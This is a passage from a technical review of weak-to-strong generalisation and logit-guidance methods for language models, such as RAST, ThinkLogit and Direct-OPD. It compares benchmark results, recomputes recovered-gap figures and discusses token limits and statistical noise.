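| Chess | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the ChatGPT answers without the ratings |

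Of the three tasks, reward modelling most resembles how companies train chatbots, and it has the worst results. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain training on human judgements will probably work poorly for models more capable than people.

The confidence loss gave the largest improvement. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It works by training the student on a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer:

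training label = (1 − w) × weak label + w × student's answer

Suppose the weak supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while the student favours "no". Plain fine-tuning pulls the student's probability of "yes" towards 70%. With w at 0.5, and the student's "no" counted as a 0% probability of "yes", the training label is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 0%, or 35%, so the student can keep answering "no". This helps only if the student is right when the two disagree. For the smaller students, which had less of an advantage over their supervisors, the confidence loss made results slightly worse.

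### Why a student can beat its supervisor, or copy it

A large model has usually learned a good deal about a task before fine-tuning, so the labels only have to indicate which part of that knowledge to use. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative but gets some of the sarcastic ones wrong. A large model that can already recognise sarcasm can learn from the other labels that the task is to judge the reviewer's opinion, and label the sarcastic reviews correctly. But if the small model labels every review containing "not" as negative, the large model can learn that rule instead. Burns and colleagues found that large models generalised better when the small model's errors were hard to imitate.

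They also found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though all of them were trained to match the labels. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels also made the correct distinction easier to find in the student's internal activations. Simple classifiers trained with correct labels averaged 72% on some of the language tasks when they read the untuned model's activations, and 78% when they read those of the model fine-tuned on weak labels. Fully fine-tuning the model on correct labels gave 82%.

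With unlimited data and training, a student would learn to reproduce its supervisor exactly. Students much larger than their supervisors showed signs of this within a single pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that point requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds that depend on the weak model's accuracy and on how well its confidence matches that accuracy. These bounds also give reason to avoid training for too long.

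Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be too optimistic for two reasons. First, the large models were trained on human writing that probably included material much like the test tasks. Knowledge that only a superhuman model has won't appear in human writing, so it may be harder to bring out. Second, future models will be very good at predicting what people would say, which could make human errors easier to copy than a small model's. The theory in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also assumes that the strong model has relevant knowledge from its original training.

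### Better ways to use weak labels

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report much higher recent results in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem. The supervisor had 0.5 billion weights and the student 4 billion, and the task was again to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two human researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Even a simple method from the agents, which trains the student first on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident about and then on all of them, recovered 68%.

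Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also recovered 94% of the performance gap on checking mathematical answers and 47% on checking code. One of the leading methods, when tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, produced an improvement no larger than the noise.

The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that scored each one against those labels. The correct labels therefore helped to select the method. People supervising a superhuman model would have no such score, so they would need a method that had already proved reliable on other models and tasks.

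### Learning to reason from a weaker model's solutions

The labels in these experiments were single answers. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained large models on small models' full worked solutions. The teachers were Qwen models that Zeng and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning, from the same collection that RAST uses. Each teacher wrote one solution to every problem in a set from MATH, and the student learned to imitate either all the solutions or only those with correct final answers. Yuan and colleagues used the same student model, trained by reinforcement learning instead, as the strong ceiling.

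The table gives accuracy in percent for a 7B student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along with the share of the gap it recovered on MATH-500.

| | MATH-500 | Gap recovered | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B teacher alone | 32.2 | | 9.8 |
| 1.5B teacher alone | 59.0 | | 20.7 |
| Student before training | 60.2 | | 25.6 |
| Student, all solutions from the 0.5B teacher | 52.0 | 41% | 16.3 |
| Student, correct solutions from the 0.5B teacher | 69.2 | 77% | 29.3 |
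| Student, all solutions from the 1.5B teacher | 71.2 | 58% | 34.8 |
| Student, correct solutions from the 1.5B teacher | 79.0 | 94% | 39.3 |
| Student trained by reinforcement learning | 80.2 | | 42.4 |

The paper's headline figure of 94% comes from the student trained only on the teacher's correct solutions. Selecting those solutions requires an answer key, so the student was not learning from unreliable supervision. Without this selection, training on the same teacher's solutions recovered 58%.

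The share of the gap recovered can be positive even when training makes the student worse. Training on all of the 0.5B teacher's solutions lowered the student's MATH-500 score by eight points from 60.2%, yet the student was still credited with recovering 41% of the gap. This is because the formula measures gains from the teacher's score of 32.2%, not from the student's score before training. Without any training, the student would have been credited with 58%.

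The measure also becomes unstable when the gap is small. For a 32B student with a 14B teacher, training on all solutions recovered 188% of the gap on MATH-500. This student beat its teacher by 3 points (15 problems), while the student trained with reinforcement learning beat the teacher by only 1.6 points (eight problems). Yuan and colleagues sampled one answer per problem, so a difference of seven problems could easily be chance.

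Training the 7B student only on the 1.5B teacher's solutions with wrong final answers still raised its average over five tests from 30.7% to 43.8%, compared with 50.8% for correct solutions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a student can learn reasoning from a solution's structure even when its result is wrong. But part of the gain probably came simply from learning to give a usable answer, since even a wrong solution can show how to set out working and finish with one of the options. Before training, the student scored 14% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

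The teacher's training mattered more than its size. On MATH-500, the 7B student scored 71.2% after learning from the 1.5B teacher and 67.2% after learning from a 32B model that had not been trained to reason. The small teacher's advantage came from reinforcement learning with checked answers, so correct answers contributed to the student's score even when Yuan and colleagues kept all of the teacher's solutions, including the wrong ones.

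RAST uses the same models, so imitation and guidance can be roughly compared. On MATH-500, the 32B model scored 83.6% after training on all of the 14B teacher's solutions, and 80.7% in RAST with the 14B model as guider. But the two studies used different sampling settings, and the 14B model itself scored 80.6% in Yuan and colleagues' tests and 78.2% in Ouyang and colleagues'. The 32B model therefore scored 3.0 points higher than its teacher and 2.5 points higher than its guider, so neither approach is clearly better on this test.

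### Later results with weak teachers

Two studies from 2026 trained 8B Qwen models on the solutions of 4B models and reached different results.

In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) repeated Yuan and colleagues' method with correct solutions only. The student averaged 48.6% on a mathematics contest and two kinds of puzzle, compared with 44.0% for its teacher and 45.4% for a student trained directly with reinforcement learning. Both students' scores are averages over five points during training, which favors methods that learn quickly, as imitation usually does. Reinforcement learning might have overtaken imitation in a longer run.

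In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B student to imitate a 4B teacher. The student's score on four mathematics contests rose from 17.0% to 45.7%, just short of the teacher's 48.8%. A more elaborate form of imitation, in which the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, raised the score to 46.5%. The student trained this way also scored 54.4% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, against the teacher's 51.8%, although its training had covered only mathematics. It may have combined the teacher's way of working with its own greater knowledge.

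In both studies, "weak" refers only to the teacher's size. Yu and colleagues' teacher solved nearly three times as many contest problems as the student did before training, whereas a person overseeing a superhuman model would be less capable than the model.

A teacher's accuracy also does not reliably predict how useful its solutions will be. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested many pairs of models and found no simple rule based on size or family. For instance, solutions from a 4B reasoning model could be of little use to a 14B student. Small teachers have the practical advantage of writing more solutions with the same compute. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) found that, with equal compute for sampling, models trained on a small model's data consistently outperformed those trained on a large model's.

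### How this differs from logit guidance

The table sets the two approaches side by side.

| | Weak-to-strong generalisation | Logit guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What passes from the small model to the large one | Labels or worked solutions | The change that training made to the small model's logits |
| Do the large model's weights change? | Yes | No |
| Is the small model needed afterwards? | No | Yes, with the small base, for every token |
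| What happens to the small model's errors? | They are in the training data, and the student may or may not copy them | Those it shares with the small base cancel out |
| Did the small model learn from good supervision? | Usually, but the student may see only its flawed labels | Yes |
| What counts as success? | The student beats its supervisor and approaches the strong ceiling | The guided target beats both the target and the guider alone, and approaches a fine-tuned target |

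Burns and colleagues train the small model on correct labels to produce a supervisor that is often right but makes plausible mistakes. They then test how well the strong model learns from the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, without seeing the correct ones.

Logit guidance has no equivalent of that test. RAST's guiders learned from rewards based on known answers, and ThinkLogit's main guider imitated DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model than the 32B target. Neither kind of guider could have learned this way if nobody could tell which answers were right and no stronger model existed. The success of guidance is therefore not evidence that unreliable supervision can train a capable model.

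A relevant experiment would train the guider on deliberately unreliable rewards and measure whether the guided target made fewer of the resulting errors than the guider. Training the guider this way might be difficult. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained small Llama models by reinforcement learning with poor supervision, such as very few problems or the model's own most common answer in place of an answer key. The models learned substantially only if they had first been fine-tuned on explicit reasoning traces.

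Guidance might still help people supervise more capable models in another way. They could carefully train a small model on tasks they can check, then use its logit difference to steer a model whose work they cannot judge. But changes that helped the small model may not suit a more capable one, and people would be least able to notice this problem on harder tasks.

### Other methods that use the name

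Several papers describe their methods as weak-to-strong because a small model improves a larger one, whether or not flawed labels are involved. In *WST* (2025), a small model learns by reinforcement learning to write instructions that help a larger model answer. In *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a trained small model and an unmodified large one take turns writing parts of a chain of thought. As in guidance, the large model's weights stay fixed, but the two models exchange only text, so they don't need a shared vocabulary. Feng and colleagues' Direct-OPD instead trains the large model on the log-ratio between a pair of small models.

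Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, use the phrase for a form of logit guidance called dynamic logit fusion. The formula is the same as in proxy-tuning, except that the program chooses a new guidance strength α for every token. It picks the value at which guidance changes the target's probabilities about as much as training changed the small model's, as measured by KL divergence. In symbols, it minimises

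[KL(guided, target) − KL(guider, small base)]² + [KL(target, guided) − KL(small base, guider)]²

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models, so the formula includes both orders. The search tries at most 20 values, generally between 0 and 2.

Suppose there are two possible tokens, and training raised the small model's probability of the first from 50% to 80%. If the target gives that token only 1%, guidance at α = 1 raises it to about 4%, a much smaller change than the small model's. Dynamic fusion would set α to about 2, raising the probability to 14%. Dynamic fusion therefore steers more strongly where the target is confident of another token, which helps if the target is wrong but does harm if it is right.

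Fan and colleagues tested the method with a 13B Llama 2 target on arithmetic, factual questions, general knowledge and summarising. The table gives average scores over five tests.

| | 1.1B guider | 7B guider |
|---|---|---|
| Guider alone | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| Target alone | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Guided, α = 1 throughout | 31.7 | 44.4 |
| Guided, α chosen for each token | 34.9 | 46.1 |
| Fine-tuned target | 47.8 | 47.8 |

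Choosing α for each token helped with both guiders and made generation only about 5% slower than a fixed α. The paper's claim that the 7B guider closes 96.4% of the gap to full fine-tuning is wrong. That figure is the guided score divided by the fine-tuned score, and by the same calculation the target would close 63% of the gap without guidance. The recovery rate is 90% with the 7B guider and 28%, not the reported 72.9%, with the 1.1B guider. Most of the 90% comes from the 7B guider already being good at these tasks, since the guided target scores only two points higher than the guider alone.

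None of these tests requires a long chain of thought. ThinkLogit would be a good method to test the rule on, because its scores dropped sharply when a fixed α was too high or too low.

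## Training the large model on the small model's logit difference

Logit guidance must run both small models for every token the large model writes. Several methods from 2026 run them only during training, which builds their effect into the large model's weights. One is Feng and colleagues' direct on-policy distillation (Direct-OPD). "On-policy" means that the large model learns from answers it wrote itself. Researchers call the large model the student, as in weak-to-strong generalisation, because its weights change.

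### How Direct-OPD works

Training requires a guider, its small base and a set of mathematics problems. Each of the 300 training steps has five parts.

1. The student writes four answers to each of 64 problems, with at most 2,048 tokens per answer.
2. At every position in an answer, the program picks out the student's 16 most probable next tokens.
3. The guider and the small base process the same text. For each of the 16 candidates, the program computes the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the guider's probability minus that of the small base's. It equals the logit difference up to a constant shared by all tokens.
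4. An update makes candidates with a high log-ratio more probable and those with a low one less probable. Candidates that the student already favors count for more.
5. A penalty, based on KL divergence, keeps the student's probabilities close to what they were before training.

After training, the student works alone. No step checks whether its answers are correct, so an answer key matters only for training the guider.

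### Training aims at the guidance formula

Consider a single position, with the text so far fixed. Training looks for the next-token probabilities P that give the highest value of

average log-ratio − w × KL(P, starting probabilities)

where the average is over tokens drawn from P and w is the weight of the penalty. This is the reinforcement learning objective behind logit guidance, with the log-ratio as the reward, so the solution has the same form:

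best probability ∝ starting probability × (guider probability / small base probability)^(1/w)

That is the guidance formula with α = 1/w. In the earlier invented example, the log-ratio is 2.36 for "Wait" and −1.64 for "So" and "Thus", and the large model initially gives "Wait" a probability of 9%. With w = 1, the untrained student scores −1.28 on the objective. A student that always wrote "Wait" would score −0.05, because the penalty would cancel the log-ratio. The highest possible score is 0.12, which the student reaches by giving "Wait" a probability of 84%, as guidance does at α = 1. Doubling w to 2 lowers the optimal probability of "Wait" to 42%, which matches guidance at α = 0.5.

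Yu and colleagues reach the same optimum with a different method. They compute the guided probabilities at each position and train the student to match them by minimising a KL divergence. This divergence is the objective above with its sign reversed, apart from a scale factor and a constant. Park and colleagues therefore added no separate penalty for drift to this method when they ran both methods as baselines.

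The equivalence leaves out a token's effect on later tokens. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* that an exact solution for whole answers would also credit each token for what follows it. Direct-OPD credits each token only for its immediate log-ratio, so, like guidance, it can miss a first step that is good for the student but too risky for the small model.

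Trained students also do not reach the optimum exactly. After Wu and colleagues trained an 8B student with a 4B pair, the KL divergence between the student and the guided model was 0.014, down from 0.107 before training. With another pair, which transferred poorly, about half of the original divergence remained.

Interpreting the log-ratio as a reward is more questionable, because that derivation assumes that the guider's training penalised drift from the small base model. Feng and colleagues set this penalty to zero when they trained their own guiders. The link between Direct-OPD and guidance still holds, because it applies to any two small models, but the link between the log-ratio and the reward used to train the guider is only approximate.

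### Learning the change instead of imitating the guider

Feng and colleagues' main guider is JustRL-1.5B, which is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained further with reinforcement learning. It scores 51.3% on AIME 2024 and 37.5% on AIME 2025, up from 28.5% and 24.0% before the further training. The table gives avg@32 scores, in percent, for three students.

| Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
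|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was already better than the guider. When Feng and colleagues trained it to imitate the guider's probabilities, its AIME 2024 score fell from 56.7% to about 50%, close to the guider's own. Training it on the log-ratio from the same guider raised the score to 63.1%. This is strong evidence that subtracting the small base model removes limitations that imitation would pass on. Qwen3-4B also gained five points, although it started 21 points above the guider.

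All three students outscore the guider, but with a second pair the guider scores higher than its students. QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B scores 72.5% on AIME 2024, while training on its log-ratio raised Qwen3-1.7B to 59.0% and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 61.2%. Running this guider alone would therefore give better results on that exam.

### Compute compared with direct reinforcement learning

Training Qwen3-1.7B this way took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. That excludes the guider's training, which takes far more compute. In Feng and colleagues' own runs, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 5,120 GPU-hours on a 1.5B model and 10,240 on a 7B model. Training the small model and transferring the change therefore takes about half as many GPU-hours as training the 7B model directly. It saves much more compute if the guider already exists or can be used for several students.

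To compare accuracy, Feng and colleagues saved the 1.5B model after 300, 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 steps and used each version as a guider for the 7B model. The resulting students scored higher on AIME 2025 than a 7B model trained directly for the same number of steps. From 600 steps onwards, they also scored higher when compared at the same elapsed time. But the researchers used the same training settings for both sizes, and settings tuned for the 7B model might have narrowed the gap. In a similar test with Qwen3 models, training a 1.7B model for 100 steps and then transferring the result brought a 4B model to 63.5%, matching direct reinforcement learning.

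### Long answers and drift

Longer training answers did not help. After 40 steps, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% over the two AIME years with training answers of about 2,000 tokens and 45.6% with about 6,000, even though the longer answers had moved the student's probabilities further in the guider's direction. Feng and colleagues suggest that, late in an answer, the text no longer resembles what the small models usually write, and their log-ratio becomes large but unreliable.

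Training on the short answers changed the student's behavior well beyond 2,000 tokens. On 64 fixed texts of up to about 16,000 tokens, the trained student's likely next tokens were closer to the guider's preferences throughout. This may be an advantage over guidance, which has to use the log-ratio until the end of the answer. ThinkLogit's guided answers averaged about 6,000 tokens, so stopping guidance partway is worth testing to see whether the answers improve.

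The weight of the penalty matters for a similar reason. If it is too low, the student can drift into text to which both small models assign low probability, where their ratio is not very informative, and if it is too high, the student hardly changes. The best fixed weight varied across model combinations, and a higher average log-ratio did not reliably mean better test scores. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust the weight during training, raising it by 1% when the average log-ratio is positive and lowering it by 1% when it is negative, within a range of 0.5 to 2.5. This range corresponds to an α from 2 down to 0.4 in the guidance formula.

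### Which differences transfer

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the logit differences between many pairs of models, at a strength equivalent to α = 1. The first model in a pair did not have to be trained from the second. The table gives average percent accuracy on eight sets of contest problems. Qwen3-8B scored 18.4% before training.

| Guider | Model subtracted | What separates them | Subtracted model alone | Guider alone | Student after training |
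|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning | 8.9 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 44.7 | 45.3 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 17.8 | 36.0 | 36.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Imitation | 0.8 | 33.7 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Size | 8.9 | 17.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-1.7B | Size | 8.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 |
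| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Size | 17.8 | 18.4 | 17.4 |

Logit differences from training on the task transferred well to the student, whether the training was reinforcement learning or imitation. When the models in a pair differed only in size, their logit difference raised the student's score by at most three points or slightly lowered it.

The contrast is partly because some of the larger models were only slightly better than the smaller ones. Qwen3-8B beats Qwen3-4B by only 0.6 points, so a large gain from that pair would be surprising. The student's gain was 38% of the gap between the 4B and 1.7B models and 30% of the gap between the 14B and 1.7B models. It was 60% of the gap for the 1.7B pair trained by reinforcement learning and about 100% for both 4B pairs. The benefit of size therefore seems to transfer less well than the benefit of training, but some of it does transfer. Yu and colleagues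 likewise raised Qwen3-8B from 17.0% to 23.0% on four contests by subtracting a 0.6B model's logits from a 4B model's, though nearly half of that gain came from one contest.

Wu and colleagues have better evidence that the direction of a change in the student's probabilities matters more than its size. It comes from two pairs that both subtract Qwen3-1.7B's logits, one with the ordinary Qwen3-4B as the guider and the other with the version trained by reinforcement learning. At α = 1, the two pairs would change the student's probabilities by similar amounts, with KL divergences of 0.42 and 0.35. The first pair raised the student's score by 3.4 points and the second raised it by 25.9.

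The gains look less impressive beside the guiders' own scores. With the 4B pair trained by reinforcement learning, the 8B student gained 27 points but scored only 0.6 points higher than the guider, which is half its size. The result with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is stronger, since the student scored nine points higher than that guider.

The imitation-trained pairs succeeded, whereas in ProxyThinker an imitation-trained guider left the target's overall score unchanged, probably because the guiders imitated different things. Wu and colleagues' 4B guider learned from 14,716 worked solutions with correct answers, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from long reasoning traces, but ProxyThinker's guider learned short answers such as "left". ProxyThinker also differed in that it dealt with images and did not train the large model.

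### Choosing the model to subtract

With the reinforcement-trained 4B guider fixed, Wu and colleagues also varied the model they subtracted.

| Model subtracted | Student after training |
|---|---|
| The guider after only 100 steps of its training | 28.1 |
| The student before training, Qwen3-8B | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, the guider's own small base | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.5 |

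Subtracting an early version of the guider removes most of what the guider's training added, so the student learns less. Subtracting the student's own starting model turns the method into plain imitation, because the student's starting probabilities cancel and only the guider's remain. Imitation works almost as well here as subtracting the small base model, unlike in Feng and colleagues' test with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, probably because this student started out much weaker than its guider and had little to lose by copying it.

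The choice matters more for older students. Pairs made up only of Qwen3 models changed the scores of three Qwen2.5 students by between −2.5 and +2.7 points. Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 1.8% of the problems before training, solved almost none afterwards. One of the other students improved on its training problems but stayed near zero on the test problems. Subtracting Qwen2.5-3B from the 4B guider instead raised the three students' scores by 6.7, 2.3 and 5.8 points.

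This rescue may be close to imitation, because Qwen2.5-3B resembles the three students and largely cancels their starting probabilities. It also has little practical value, since the rescued students score 6.5% to 9.1% while the guider alone scores 44.7%.

The KL divergence between the student and the subtracted model before training would not have predicted these failures. It was 0.34 to 0.66 where Qwen3 pairs failed on Qwen2.5 students, but above 1 for three Qwen3 students that gained between 17 and 29 points. The pair and the student can also come from different generations, since R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B successfully taught Qwen3-8B.

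On programming problems, the same combinations succeeded and the same ones failed, usually with smaller effects. Reinforcement learning on code raised the 4B guider's score by 0.8 points, but the guider's log-ratio raised the 8B student's score by 2.3. In ProxyThinker, too, one guider gained little from a change that helped the large model more.

### Checking whether early and late training agree

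*Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third small model, saved halfway through the guider's reinforcement learning, to split the log-ratio into an early change and a late one. Suppose that at one position, relative to the alternatives, the first half of training raised the log-probability of "Wait" by 2 and the second half lowered it by 1. At another position, each half raised it by 0.5. Direct-OPD treats the two positions alike because the total is +1 in both, even though later training partly undid the earlier increase at the first position.

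Waypoint-OPD multiplies the log-ratios at each position by the cosine similarity between the early and late changes, and ignores the position if the similarity is negative. Ouyang and colleagues also used cosine similarity in RAST, but computed it over the whole vocabulary. Hou and colleagues use only the student's 16 most likely tokens, remove any constant shared by all of them, and then weight them by probability, which avoids the flaws of RAST's measure.

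They trained three students with a 4B guider, which alone averages 56.1% across seven sets of contest problems. The 30B model in the table uses only about 3B of its weights for each token.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 27.3 | 28.0 |
| Imitating the guider | 51.0 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| Direct-OPD | 54.0 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| Waypoint-OPD | 56.1 | 59.2 | 57.9 |

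Waypoint-OPD scores about two points higher than Direct-OPD. On five programming scores, the average gain is between 1.2 and 2.7 points. Shuffling the weights among positions lowered the 8B student's mathematics score to 51.2%, below the 53.5% it reached with no weighting, so the weights carry information about particular positions. The exact choice of halfway checkpoint hardly matters, since checkpoints from steps 500, 600 and 700 gave almost identical results.

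But even with this improvement, the 8B student only matches the 4B guider. On contest mathematics, running the guider alone would be as accurate and take less compute. The 14B student scores three points higher than the guider.

### Guided models and trained students compared directly

Feng, Yu, Wu, Hou and their colleagues do not report how well their pairs guide the same large models without training them, although the formula makes this an obvious comparison. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation*, with Qwen3-4B-Base as the large model and Qwen3-1.7B-Base before and after reinforcement learning as the small pair.

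They took guiders from four points in the small model's training, separately for mathematics, programming and instruction following. They used each guider both to steer the 4B model and to train a Direct-OPD student. The two approaches scored similarly in mathematics and instruction following. In programming, they scored similarly with three of the four guiders, but with the earliest one, steering did much worse than training.

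On the final mathematics tests, the guided model averaged 33.0% over two AIME years and the AMC, compared with 13.6% without guidance. In Yang and colleagues' results, the trained students averaged 31.1% with Direct-OPD and 33.0% with Waypoint-OPD on the same tests. Training therefore seems to provide roughly the same benefit as guidance, as the theory predicts, at least for this pair.

Yang and colleagues' guidance includes a safeguard that ThinkLogit and RAST lack. Contrastive decoding showed that the ratio between two models' probabilities can be huge even for a token that is very unlikely under both. When both probabilities are below a threshold, Yang and colleagues set any increase from the guidance to zero but keep decreases. In programming, the guided model did worse than the guider alone without this safeguard and better with it. Direct-OPD has a similar protection because it scores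 only tokens to which the student assigns high probability.

Yang and colleagues also combine the two routes. The guided model writes answers, a program keeps the correct ones, and the large model learns to imitate them. Training on 2,623 correct answers raised the 4B model to 36.1%, three points above the guided model that wrote them. Training on 3,467 correct solutions from the much stronger Qwen3-14B gave only 33.1%. The large model may learn more easily from answers it helped generate.

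When they trained one student on all three kinds of task, this method took 14.8 GPU-hours and averaged 47.1%, compared with 108.4 GPU-hours and 44.7% for Direct-OPD. These GPU-hours exclude training the guiders, which both methods need. Unlike Direct-OPD, this method needs a way to check the student's answers, so it would not work on questions without known solutions or tests.

Guidance slows generation. On one GPU, the 4B model generated 5,600 tokens per second alone and 2,400 with the two 1.7B models running beside it. The slowdown is larger than ThinkLogit's because the small models are closer in size to the target. A Direct-OPD student runs at full speed, but developers need enough memory to train it and have to repeat the training for every new large model. They also fix the strength of the change during training, whereas guidance allows a different α for each question. The small pair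 can be reused with either method, and *Proxy OPD* (2026) makes this reuse a central aim.

The large model usually scores about the same with guidance as it does after training, so a developer can try several guiders by guidance first and then train with only the best one. Yang and colleagues did this, but they did not choose by score alone. For instruction following, they chose an earlier guider because later ones scored higher but led to very short, repetitive answers.

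## When the gains hold: comparing the studies

Most papers on logit guidance emphasise the gain over the unguided target, but combining the models is worthwhile only if the result also beats the guider alone. The studies also differ in their token limits, sampling and baselines, so their gains are not directly comparable.

### Measuring from the guider's score

On AIME 2024, guidance from RAST's pair of 7B models raises the untrained 32B model's score from 3.3% to 16.4%. The trained 32B model scores 27.6%, so guidance closes 54% of the gap between the untrained and trained 32B models. But the trained 7B model scores 15.6% by itself, so adding the untrained 32B model and a second 7B model closes only 7% of the gap between the trained 7B and 32B models.

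Ouyang and colleagues report the trained 7B model's scores but calculate recovery only from the untrained target. The table shows recovery calculated from the untrained target and from the trained 7B model, for the 32B target with the 7B pair.

| Test | 7B guider alone | Guided 32B | Trained 32B | Gap closed, from target | Gap closed, from guider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.3 | 79.0 | 81.3 | 82% | 54% |
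| AIME 2024 | 15.6 | 16.4 | 27.6 | 54% | 7% |
| AMC 2023 | 55.9 | 58.4 | 69.6 | 35% | 18% |
| Minerva | 25.9 | 32.0 | 33.6 | 87% | 79% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.5 | 41.7 | 44.9 | 73% | 41% |
| GSM8K | 91.9 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 50% | 66% |

The guided target beats the guider on all six tests, by an average of 2.8 points. With the 14B pair, the average lead is 2.7 points. The untrained target beats the 7B guider only on GSM8K, where it scores 93.1%.

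The trained 14B model averages 53.5% over the six tests on its own, while the 32B target guided by the 7B pair averages 53.7%. Guidance therefore uses three models with 46 billion weights in total to do about as well as one model with 14 billion. It still makes sense for someone who can afford reinforcement learning on a 7B model but not on a 14B one, though it makes little sense for someone choosing among models that others have already trained.

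The smallest guider may give the best evidence that the combination is better than either model alone. With guidance from a 1.5B model, the untrained 32B target's score on MATH-500 rises from 68.6% to 73.7%. Ouyang and colleagues do not report the 1.5B guider's own scores, but Yuan and colleagues measured a trained 1.5B model from the same collection at 59.0%. There are no guider scores for the Llama and programming experiments, so the guider alone might do better than the combination there.

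In average score, ThinkLogit's guidance closes 30% of the gap between the target and the fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and 35% of the gap between the guider and that same fine-tuned model. These figures are similar, but the averages combine tests where the guider is strong with tests where it is close to guessing. On AIME 2025, guidance closes 41% of the gap from the target and 2% of the gap from the guider.

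Zhang and colleagues did not score the 7B guider alone, but based on Liu and colleagues' measurements, the guided target was 2.5 points ahead of it on AIME 2024 and 1.5 points ahead on the AMC. With the 1.5B guider, the leads were 6.3 and 11.0 points. A better guider therefore raises the guided score but can leave less for the target to add.

### What the token limit changes

ThinkLogit's guider, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, scores 16.2% on AIME 2024 and 18.8% on AIME 2025 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In Feng and colleagues' tests, which used quite different settings, it scores 28.5% and 24.0%.

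| | ThinkLogit | RAST | Direct-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit per answer | 8,192 | 16,384 | 31,744 |
| Answers per problem | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Temperature | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

(RAST's untrained Qwen models are the exception, with one greedy answer per problem.)

The limit is the most likely reason for the guider's low score in ThinkLogit, but the prompts and temperatures also differ, so the 12-point gap does not isolate the limit's effect.

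With the longer limit, the guider alone scores higher on both exams than ThinkLogit's guided target does with the shorter one (28.5% against 22.5%, and 24.0% against 19.2%). The guider might not score higher if both had 32,000 tokens, because the guided target would probably improve too.

However, the guided target uses far more computation than the guider at the same token limit, because each of its tokens uses about 35 billion weights rather than 1.5 billion. Ignoring the extra attention computation on long texts, a 32,768-token answer from the guider takes about a sixth as much computation as an 8,192-token answer from the guided target. On these figures, someone with AIME problems to solve and a fixed amount of compute would do better to run the guider alone with a longer token limit. The guided target's advantage in science and programming is more likely to hold, because a longer limit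 would have to add 13 points on GPQA Diamond and 18 on LiveCodeBench for the guider to catch up.

Zhang and colleagues describe three failures in which the guided target stopped making progress well before the end of its answer, which suggests that extra tokens would not always help. These examples are hand-picked, and it would be more useful to know what share of answers reached the token limit and how many of those were still making progress.

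The token limit can't explain why RAST's guided 32B model barely beats its 7B guider. RAST's answers average at most 2,127 tokens in any setting (a 7B target on the AIME), far below the limit of 16,384, though a few may have reached it.

### Gains that could be chance

When guidance raises R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024, the difference is four answers out of 240.

A rough standard error for an accuracy p over n answers is

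√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.46 and n = 240, the standard error of a score is 3.2 points, and that of the difference between two such scores is about 4.5 points. A gain of 1.7 points is therefore no evidence either way. The formula treats every answer as an independent draw, but the 240 answers come from only 30 problems, so it understates the error in estimating how the method would do on other problems, which is usually what people care about. For these particular 30 problems, it overstates the error, since a model solves some of them every time and others never.

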